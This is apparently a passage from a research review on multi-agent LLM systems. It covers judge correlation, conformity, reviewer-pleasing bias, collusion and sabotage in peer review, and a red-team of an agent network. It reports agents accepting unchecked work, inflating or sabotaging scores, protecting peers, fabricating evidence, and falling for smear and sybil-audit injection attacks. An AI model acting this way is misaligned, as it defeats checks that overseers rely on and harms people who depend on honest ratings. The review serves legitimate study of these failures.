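The three most accurate judges made the most similar mistakes, although they came from three different companies. They still formed the best panel. The effective number measures how much evidence a panel's agreement adds, and a panel of mediocre judges can score well on it.

Part of the high correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges all appear to err together whenever the key is wrong. If 4% of the key were wrong and each judge independently misjudged another 4% of pairs, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to the key made little difference, but they tested this on small models, which make many more errors of their own.

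Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar deficit among nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

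Across three sets of questions, simulated panels of ten people had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison may favor people, since the same pool of people supplied the answer key. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

### The same peers can change both the answer and its score

A discussion can influence the agent that writes an answer and also the judge that scores it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated these effects in three steps:

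1. An agent answered a question in one to three sentences.
2. It answered again, either with no new information or after reading scripted replies from six named people. The replies were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split.
3. Judges scored the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the replies and once with them.

All the second answers to a question started from the same first answer, so any systematic differences between them must come from the replies. The two scores in step 3 are for identical text, so any consistent difference between the scores must come from the judge.

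Wrong replies changed the answers more than correct ones did. On TruthfulQA, the researchers used a classifier to estimate how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. Average estimated support was 14.2% with no replies, 9.0% after correct replies and 32.6% after wrong ones.

Of the six judges, Mistral 7B tended to raise its scores when the visible replies were correct and lower them when they were wrong. On the same questions, four others, including GPT-5.4 mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no such pattern. When one of those four was the judge, wrong replies from peers made answers worse but raised the answers' scores, so an operator would underestimate the damage.

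These results don't show that the judges were deferring, because the analysis didn't check whether each answer agreed with the replies. The judges were also unreliable to begin with. Without the answer key, the four open-weight judges gave known-correct answers an average of 3.91 and known-wrong ones 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 with the key. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could first score the answer without the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes that score.

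### Do peers mislead more easily than they correct?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions before and after seeing the answers of six scripted peers. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Peers | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
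|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | – |
| All correct | – | 51.5% |

Compared with the mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while unanimous correct peers raised helpful changes by 19. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the right answer already had the most support in the mixed group, so a model that follows the largest faction would often have been corrected there too. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Its helpful changes rose less only because they were already at 55.6% in the mixed group. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers in the experiment gave no reasons.

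A study with real peers points the other way. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used five copies of GPT-4o and looked at questions on which the copies disagreed. When agents reconsidered without seeing any peers, 37% of their answers changed, so experiments without this control can mistake ordinary wavering for conformity. Among the answers that survived reconsideration, 29% switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen:

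- 349 switched from wrong to right.
- 295 switched from right to wrong.
- 316 switched from one wrong answer to another.

When at least one peer had the right answer, agents were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the right one than from the right answer to a wrong one (33% against 24%, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer). Whether peers correct an agent more easily than they mislead it depends a lot on whether any of them has the right answer, and about half of the agents that were firmly wrong had no such peer.

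Discussion did not make the agents' majority answer more accurate. The majority was right on 77.35% of all questions, whether the agents read one another's reasoning or each reconsidered alone. Discussion used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

Groups of smaller models did no better. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of a model and found that agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Debate was no more accurate than letting each copy correct itself, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

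Agents vary widely in how readily they give in to a majority. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that yielded ranged from 8% to 90% across four models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, who judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, where an operator is most likely to want a second opinion.

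### Agreeing before the evidence is in

Groups can also agree before members have told one another what they know. Psychologists test for this with a "hidden profile". Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B. All four know the same three points in favour of A, and each also knows one point in favour of B that nobody else knows. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, so all four prefer A. If they pooled their information, they would have three points for A and four for B.

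Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss choices of this kind, such as hiring and property decisions, and then vote. It ran 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

That last result is why the test points to premature agreement. The models could weigh the facts, and each group collectively had all of them, so the failure must have occurred in the discussion. Either agents didn't mention what only they knew, or the others gave it too little weight once most of the group favoured A. Anthropic's scores don't show which of these happened, or whether a group agreed on the wrong option or split two against two.

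An agent may stay silent because it assumes the others know what it knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses similar tasks, in which the agents are not told whether their information differs.

A secret ballot would not help here. All four agents would independently vote for A before the discussion, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. Raters in this position need to share what they have found, even if they keep their verdicts private.

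People have the same trouble. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with groups of three agents on a logic puzzle, in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents followed majorities more than the people did, brought up fewer of the cards that only one member had picked, and settled on an answer earlier.

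The agent groups' results were not clearly worse than the human groups', though. When only one member started with the right answer, 46% to 51% of agent groups ended with a lower average score than that member had started with. For human groups the range was 53% to 79%, but only 96 groups started that way. Even when all three agents started with the right answer, 35% of groups had a lower score after talking.

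### When a population holds a view it would otherwise leave

In larger populations, deference can sustain an unpopular view. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated 50 agents at a time, all running the same model. At each step, one agent saw which of two opinions every other agent held, then chose its own.

Agents on Gemma 3 27B always moved towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run stayed there. They always ended up favouring "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split.

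One formula fitted almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agents' bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if only 3.5% of the group holds that opinion, each agent chooses it about 3.5% of the time, so the population stays where it is. With a stronger bias of h = 0.3, the population would return to the first opinion. Populations of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck like this on more than 60% of the pairs, and populations of ChatGPT agents could on about 30%.

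These simulations show that the same agents can settle on opposite views depending on where they start. If "accept" and "reject" behave in the same way, reviewers could keep accepting after a run of early acceptances, even though they would have moved towards rejection from an even split. The simulations don't quite show that a population can hold views its members reject when alone, because the researchers estimated the bias from prompts that already displayed the group's opinions and never asked agents for their view without them.

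### Revising until the reviewer stops objecting

Agreement between an author and a reviewer can be misleading too. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a Google DeepMind system in which agents draft mathematical arguments and reviewer agents send them back for revision. Sometimes an author agent can't fix a flaw but keeps revising to satisfy the reviewer, and the argument can end up with an error that the reviewer no longer detects. The researchers call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and say it is relatively rare, but don't give a rate.

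This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a flaw each time it reads a passage, and the author keeps rewording the passage without fixing the flaw. Over ten rounds, the chance that the flaw gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An approval after many rounds is therefore weaker evidence than one on the first attempt, unless the author can show what it fixed.

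The system also had the reverse problem, in which author and reviewer never agreed and the reasoning got worse with each revision. Review still seems worth having. The system solved 48% of the problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, compared with 19% for the model it was built on. It also had more computing time and better tools, so the gain can't all be attributed to review. But in one problem that Zheng and colleagues examined, reviewers caught several errors, which the agents then corrected.

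### Mixed models, private answers and protected dissent

Mixing models has limited benefits. In Hossain and colleagues' test, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). The errors of leading and small models were barely correlated (0.07), but a majority vote of the three best judges, the Gemini models and the small models was less accurate than a vote of the three best judges alone. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. In Tak and colleagues' groups, mixing models helped only because it produced more varied first answers. That variety raised the average score but also made groups more likely to lose their best member's answer.

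Variety among agents may be more useful for preventing unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that a panel that was unanimously wrong caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one.

There is also some evidence that private voting reduces conformity. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. But Tak and colleagues' agents all answered privately before the discussion and still followed the majority afterwards, so a private first answer protects against deference only if the operator counts that answer rather than the later one.

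Allowing agents to dissent does not ensure that they will. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a return to the office, and assigned 16 of them a private belief that it was wrong. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. The prompts told them that they wanted to fit in and that most others seemed to agree, but 52% to 92% still conformed without those cues.

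YS then added a message from a dissenter who asked whether anyone else had concerns. Open opposition rose sharply in 48% of discussions with GPT-4o but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, so one outspoken critic is a weak safeguard. The opponents did state their real view when asked privately. This suggests that an operator should ask every rater for objections in private and then publish them without names, though YS didn't test that.

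Telling agents to think for themselves is easier, but it also makes them less likely to follow good advice. Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before finalising their answers. Harmful changes of answer fell from 64% to 41% when all the peers were wrong, but helpful changes also fell, from 53% to 33%, when peers were correct. Hao and colleagues' prompt for independence also reduced both kinds of change, and accuracy did not detectably improve when they used it without knowing which answers were right.

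Agents may be more accurate when they combine their own judgement with their peers' than when they rely on either alone. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents check news claims and used a formula to weigh each agent's own judgement against its peers'. With GPT-4o and every agent connected to all the others, accuracy was 74% when the agent's own judgement had no weight, 85% when it had a weight of 0.75, and 80% when only its own judgement counted. The best weight presumably depends on how reliable the peers are, so an operator would need some work whose quality is already known to set it.

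### What would settle the question

Researchers could extend the herding test with sound and flawed proofs by having the same raters judge the proofs under four conditions:

- Each rater works alone.
- Raters see one another's findings, such as a suspected error on a particular line, but not their verdicts.
- Raters see both findings and verdicts.
- The author revises its proof until the raters approve it.

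The main measure would be how often a unanimous approval is wrong. The rate among raters working alone would show the effect of shared blind spots. Letting raters see each other's findings would show how much pooled evidence helps, and adding their verdicts would show how much harm deference does. The last condition would measure reviewer-pleasing, which Zheng and colleagues described but did not count.

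Existing results suggest that as models improve, raters may defer less to one another but be wrong together more often. Mythos 5 was far better than the other models at using facts that only one group member knew, but the most accurate judges in Hossain and colleagues' study also shared the most errors. If future raters do share more errors, agreement among them would need outside checks even if they never saw one another's ratings.

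## Do agents collude or sabotage when ratings decide who gains?

Most raters in the previous experiments had no stake in the result. A reviewer that competes with the authors it reviews can gain by marking down a rival or by trading high scores with an ally.

Agents are coordinating only if their ratings depend on what they expect from one another. Members of a group may also give one another high scores just because a model prefers text that resembles its own. This bias can help the same agents that collusion would, but it doesn't depend on getting anything in return, so breaking up pairs of agents that rate each other highly won't remove it.

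### Do models favour their own work?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

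This measure doesn't penalise a model for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a given competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also liked its answers best. Still, the eight judges overrated their own answers on average. They gave them an average place of about 3.4, when accurate rankings would average 4.5.

Simpler measures can mislead. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of open-weight models, where a family is a developer's series of related models. No judge scored its own output. By the obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi not at all. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family, the two had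 the same bias:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Much of it seems to come from familiarity. Text from a judge's own family was easier for the judge to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

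Other tests find little or no self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, papers and films. The models generally preferred AI text, but they favoured their own by 1.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis would probably have detected an advantage of five points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. The paper also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down.

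Differences in paper quality can also make AI reviewers look biased towards AI authors. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers who used AI gave higher scores than those who didn't, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 for AI-assisted ones. The larger gap for AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality. AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

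*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without writing style as a cue. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200, then judged the selections. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity and dropped two judges that barely distinguished between selections. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it.

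These results suggest that much of the bias comes from style. Hiding names prevents the label effect but leaves the style visible. In Ansari and colleagues' test, showing names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Keeping judges from scoring work by their own model or a related one is more reliable than hiding names.

### From prices to ratings

Anthropic tested coordination with a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

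Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price, close to cost, when they compete hard. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence.

The result only partly applies to ratings. A seller that keeps its price high earns a larger margin on its own sales, but a generous rating benefits only its target. The rater gains only if the target returns the favour, so the two must meet again, recognise each other and know what rating the other gave. Public, signed ratings make this easy, much as the listings board did for prices, while hidden ratings and random assignment make it harder.

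Agents that compete for a fixed number of places can't all gain by giving each other top marks, because nobody would move up. Colluding agents therefore have to leave somebody out. But if a score only has to pass a threshold, such as a minimum for access to a tool, every agent can gain from inflated ratings.

The pricing game does show that agents will coordinate against others' interests when they benefit. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar willingness in strategic games, where agents accepted secret tools for colluding that they acknowledged were unfair. How often they accepted depended on their objectives and on how the offer described the tool.

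### Partners that stop checking each other

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies a setup closer to rating. Two agents each check a piece of code, then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after reading the partner's complete work log, but the log never fits into the messages they can send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. However, each verdict that correctly judges the partner's work earns 10 points.

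*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this undermines the rule. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting its work earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.87, the rate in their experiment, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. Accepting unchecked work earns more points than rejecting it whenever the partner is right more than half the time, and the incentive grows as agents improve. Shi and colleagues, who designed the game, found that pairs came to accept each other's unchecked work in about 94% of runs across ten models.

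"Collusion" is a strong word for this, because accepting benefits an agent regardless of what its partner does. Agents don't need to make a deal or wait for a favour in return, although some pairs did make explicit agreements.

Cahyono let pairs of agents on three models form the habit of accepting each other's unchecked work, then announced that the rewards had stopped. The pairs still did this in 56%, 100% and 97% of later episodes, while pairs that had never received rewards never did. When one partner was replaced after the rewards stopped, the other still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit.

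When Cahyono let the agents see the full logs and planted errors in one partner's work, the other rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. Apparently the agents had learned that a summary was good enough and were not protecting their partners. The remedy is therefore to make the required check possible, or to reward raters for checking. Luo and colleagues trained a model with rewards that depended on the evidence behind each verdict, and the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unchecked work fell from 65% to 1%.

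Some evidence also suggests that models protect a peer without being told to. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores among the ways they do this.

### When a review can shut out a rival

Some conferences now use past results to decide who may take part. ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, counts only authors with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. A low score can therefore get a competitor's paper rejected and also keep that competitor out of the reviewer pool. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conferences with agents that choose the actions they expect to bring the most acceptances.

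In the basic version, 500 agents in five research areas write papers and review them. Four reviewers from the same area score each paper, and the top 27% are accepted. A saboteur reports a score two levels below its honest score, and a colluder gives an ally's paper the top score. An audit has a 1% chance of catching each false review, and a reviewer who is caught is barred from submitting for two rounds.

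Collusion mainly changed which papers were accepted, and sabotage made the scores less informative. For every 1% of reviews that were false, collusion changed 4.4% of the accepted list and sabotage changed 0.7%. Sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20, while collusion barely affected it.

Collusion and sabotage also reinforce each other. Suppose that sabotage removes one accepted paper and that 70 rejected papers have an equal chance of replacing it. A saboteur with one of those papers has a 1 in 70 chance of benefiting. If it belongs to a ring of five, each with one paper among the 70, the ring's chance is 5 in 70. A member that values its allies' success as much as its own therefore expects to gain five times as much from each act of sabotage, at the same risk of an audit. In the simulations, ring members marked down outsiders 12 to 23 percentage points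 more often than other reviewers did.

Reviewers sabotaged far more often when authors with higher past scores could submit more papers. They took 61% of their chances to sabotage, compared with 10% when every author could submit the same number. The total quality of accepted papers fell by 13.5%, compared with 1.5% under equal limits.

### Why a larger pool may not help

Whether growth protects a conference depends on how it assigns reviewers. Li and colleagues measure a paper's exposure to collusion by the number of allies it can expect among its reviewers:

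E = R × m / (A − 1)

If a paper's R reviewers are drawn at random from the other agents in a pool of A, and its author has m allies in that pool, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is E = Rm/(A − 1). The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E. For example, a member of a 20-agent ring has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper and a pool of 100, E is 0.77 and the chance is about 58%. In a pool of 10,000, E is 0.0076 and the chance is below 1%.

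This protection disappears if reviewers can bid for the papers they want. If the organisers grant each ally's bid with probability π before filling the other places at random, the chance that an ally gets the paper is at least

1 − (1 − π)^m.

With 19 allies and π = 10%, the chance is at least 86% however many honest reviewers join, because this formula doesn't include the size of the pool. For a pool of 10,000, the table shows the share of a ring's papers that were accepted because of collusion.

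| Assignment | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| 10% of allies' bids granted | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids granted | 29.2% | 71.0% |

To keep a 20-agent ring's chance of getting a friendly reviewer below 10%, the organisers would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids. This limit would make bidding almost useless for matching reviewers to papers they understand, unless the organisers could tell which bids came from allies.

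Exposure also predicted the damage when agents chose their own allies. With about 100 allies each, they reduced the total quality of accepted papers by 18.3% in a pool of 250, but by only 2.7% in a pool of 1,000. Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores is an easy partial defence that removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50.

Growth creates another problem when only authors with accepted papers may review, because newcomers can't sabotage established agents in return. Li and colleagues let the population grow from 500 to 2,000. With honest reviewers, the acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher for established agents' papers than for newcomers' papers. With collusion and sabotage, the gap was 2.7 points. Letting authors stay eligible to review for longer narrowed the gap when agents were honest but widened it when they colluded and sabotaged.

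### Language models in rings

Li and colleagues then replaced the calculating agents with language models. Each conference had 50 agents, including two rings of five, and all ran on either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.7-Flash. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the chance, in conferences where every author could submit the same number of papers.

| Agents | Outside rings | In rings, counting allies' papers | In rings, counting only own papers |
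|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen | 13% | 30% | 26% |

The rates in the middle column stayed high when the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers. Members had originally been trying to maximise the whole ring's acceptances, which could have made the high rates rational. Calculating agents that counted only their own papers sabotaged slightly less inside rings (14%) than outside them (17%), so payoffs don't explain the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to a bias towards one's own group, which earlier studies had found in language models. The prompt may also have contributed, because it still told members that they belonged to an "informal alliance".

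The prompts described the rings and listed the false scores that each reviewer could report, so the experiment shows how readily models use such options, but not whether they would think of them on their own.

The damage to quality also did not reappear with DeepSeek agents. When they could sabotage, the total quality of accepted papers was 8.4% higher than in the honest version. One likely reason is that authors submitted more often. They chose to submit nothing in 7% of decisions, down from 13%. Because a fixed percentage of submissions is accepted, more submissions mean more accepted papers, so the higher total doesn't show that reviewers chose better.

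### Agents told to collude

In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked collusion from bids to final scores in a simulated conference with 140 reviewers and 100 papers. They ran the simulation first with honest agents, then with some agents instructed to collude. The experiment therefore measures the effects of collusion, but not how often agents would choose to collude.

The colluders formed rings of two or three with overlapping expertise and bid as high as they could on one another's papers. Rings got at least one member assigned to review 72% to 77% of the targeted papers, compared with 28% to 30% when the same agents bid honestly. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. Since each paper had three reviewers, its average score rose by about 0.9.

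The effect on the whole conference was much smaller. Even with about half of the reviewing authors colluding, the average score rose only from 4.34 to 4.72. With or without collusion, the reviewers' top 30 papers included about 23 of the 30 that an independent grader had picked as best. A ring can therefore help its own papers a lot without much visible change in the overall results.

Detectors didn't reliably find the rings from the bids either. With 18 colluders, one detector flagged 89 reviewers, 16 of whom were colluders. A stricter one flagged about four reviewers, about three of whom were colluders. Honest experts in the same field also bid on one another's papers, which makes many of them look like a ring.

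### How people rate their rivals

People can rate unfairly without colluding. In 2016 Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing published an experiment called the Art Exhibition Game, in which participants drew pictures, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's submissions. In one version each accepted picture earned a fixed prize, while in the other the artists accepted to an exhibition split its prize, so each rejection left more money for those accepted.

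Competition led to more varied and innovative pictures, but also less fair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Reviewers rejected more pictures without improving the average quality of those they accepted, because they also rejected more of the good ones. Outsiders judged the pictures' quality in more than 23,000 evaluations.

eBay originally showed buyers and sellers each other's feedback as soon as it was posted, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and retaliate if it was negative. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found this pattern in the timing of negative feedback. Dissatisfied buyers who expected retaliation had a reason not to complain, which helps explain why nearly all the ratings were positive. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. This protected buyers who complained honestly, but it also removed warnings about bad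 buyers.

Airbnb continued to let guests and hosts review each other but changed when the reviews appear. Under simultaneous reveal, the site withholds each review until both are in or the deadline has passed. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz compared this rule with immediate display in a large randomised experiment. Simultaneous reveal increased the number of reviews, reduced both retaliation and returned favours, and lowered ratings slightly. But the changes in feedback did not lead guests to better hosts.

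In a market for agents, the rule would protect only one exchange at a time, so an agent that trades with the same partner every day could still retaliate the next day.

### Selection rules that no agent can turn to its own advantage

Revealing ratings simultaneously doesn't help when raters compete for the same prize, because each can gain by marking down the others even without seeing their ratings. An impartial mechanism is a selection rule under which no agent's ratings can change its own chance of being selected, so it removes this motive.

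The simplest version divides the agents into two halves that rate each other. Suppose an operator needs to select two of four agents, A, B, C and D. It puts A and B in one half and C and D in the other, then selects the higher-scoring agent from each half.

| Target | Scores received | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 from C, 6 from D | 13 |
| B | 6 from C, 8 from D | **14** |
| C | 8 from A, 7 from B | **15** |
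| D | 5 from A, 9 from B | 14 |

B and C win. A can't overtake B by changing its ratings, because it rates only C and D. If A cuts C's score from 8 to 1, D wins instead of C, but A still loses to B by 13 to 14. No agent can improve its own chances this way, because each competes only with the other member of its half, and the two don't rate each other.

If the operator divides the agents into halves at random, the two best agents end up in the same half a third of the time, and one of them loses its place to a weaker agent.

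In a 2011 paper, *Sum of Us*, Noga Alon and colleagues worked out how much quality such rules can guarantee when agents approve or don't approve of one another. They proved that no impartial rule can guarantee any level of quality without using chance. For example, suppose A and B approve of each other, nobody else receives an approval, and the rule must select one agent. Say it selects A. If B withdraws its approval of A, B still loses, because an impartial rule doesn't let B's approvals affect B's own result. B now has the only approval, but the rule selects an agent with none.

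Splitting the agents into random halves avoids this problem. To select a single agent, the operator can have one half vote on the other. The most popular agent has a 50% chance of being in the half that receives votes, and on average half of its supporters are in the half that votes. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many approvals as the most popular agent. Felix Fischer and Max Klimm later found a rule that guarantees half, which is the most any impartial rule can guarantee when selecting one agent. The guarantees approach the best possible result as the number of places to fill grows.

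### How colluding pairs escape

All these guarantees apply only to an agent acting alone. In the example, the two losers, A and D, can agree to give each other 10. A's total then rises from 13 to 17, beating B's 14, and D's rises from 14 to 19, beating C's 15. Both win, although neither has affected its own result with its own rating. The division also makes the deal easier, because A and D no longer compete with each other.

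A pair can do this only if its two agents are in different halves. Random assignment separates a given pair two-thirds of the time in a group of four and about half the time in a large group. An operator that knows which agents have the same owner could put them in the same half, where they can't rate one another. This doesn't work for fake accounts if the operator doesn't know who owns them.

Another defence is to prevent two agents from reviewing each other. AAAI, a large AI conference, did this in 2026 after finding signs that reviewers had coordinated their bids for papers to review. But a ring of three can still trade favours if A helps B, B helps C and C helps A.

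Impartiality also removes only the selfish motive for sabotage. A member of a ring can still mark down an ally's rival in the other half. Li and colleagues' language models often sabotaged outsiders even when their goal covered only their own papers, so some agents might sabotage others even when it can't help them. Impartiality doesn't give raters a reason to read the work either, because their reports don't affect their own chances.

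## Can a few agents control a population's reputation scores?

A ring mainly changes its own members' results, while capture lets a few agents set the scores that everyone else relies on. Those agents may need few accounts of their own if they can get respected agents to rate others on their behalf.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests of whether a few agents can control reputation scores on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. The agents had been posting, trading and sending private messages for weeks. They voted on one another's contributions, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools.

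### A smear through a trusted agent

The attacker, Alice, manipulated another agent, Bob, into posting a false claim that a third agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. Alice then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add invented support, but never posted itself. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

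Alice used Bob's reputation without risking its own. Bob's owner had not written or approved the post, and nothing in the activity led back to Alice. Making identities harder to create would not have prevented this, because the claim spread through established members of the platform. Giving respected agents more weight could have made it worse. The downvotes also gave the dissenter a reason to keep quiet next time, since it could lose access to tools if its score was low.

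The test shows that such a smear can work, but not how often. Microsoft Research describes a single campaign and doesn't report how many attempts failed or what happened to Charlie's score. The figure of 42 also includes any agents that commented because Alice had prompted them.

### Three auditors who vouched for one another

In another test, Alice registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same agent about a made-up audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. An agent that tried to check the story was therefore only asking Alice again. Many agents complied. One named five of its private contacts and summarised their conversations, and another added text from Alice to its own standing instructions.

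These accounts seemed credible without a good record because of their names and because they backed one another up. The victims counted how many accounts agreed without checking that they were independent. An agent could be fooled about a reputation in the same way if it accepts references chosen by the agent it is evaluating. It could guard against this with little effort by choosing its own referees.

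Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". A few began warning others about suspicious content without being told to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research did not repeat the attacks on a similar population without the manifesto. The manifesto also spread much as the smear did, through one prominent post that changed many agents' behavior.

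### How one agent can outweigh many

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) explains when a single agent can take over a group's opinion. In its model, an agent's view after each round is a mix of its initial view, its current view and its neighbours' views. The researchers found that the model closely matched how groups of language models behaved.

In a simple case, n honest agents start out certain that a claim is false (0), and one attacker always insists that it is true (1). Each honest agent gives a weight of γ to its initial view and divides the rest equally among all the other agents. The honest agents' belief in the claim settles at

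(1 − γ) / (1 + γ(n − 1)).

If γ = 0, the honest agents' belief reaches 1 however many of them there are, because only the attacker's belief stays fixed. If γ = 0.1, it settles at 0.50 with nine honest agents and at 0.08 with 99. If γ = 0.5, it settles at 0.10 even with nine. A population is therefore much harder to manipulate if its members keep some weight on their initial beliefs.

Stubborn agents also have more trouble agreeing when they should. Abedini and colleagues instead let agents lower their trust in particular neighbours during the discussion, which reduced the attacker's influence even when the attacker adapted.

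Removing the attackers may not undo the damage. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed fabricators among honest agents that could exchange messages, keep private memories and search a shared set of web pages. The fabricators promoted 540 false claims, and up to 96% of honest agents accepted them. When the fabricators stopped, acceptance barely fell, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Corrections of specific claims worked better than general warnings given in advance, but even the largest reduction left acceptance at 27.8%, down from 84.4%.

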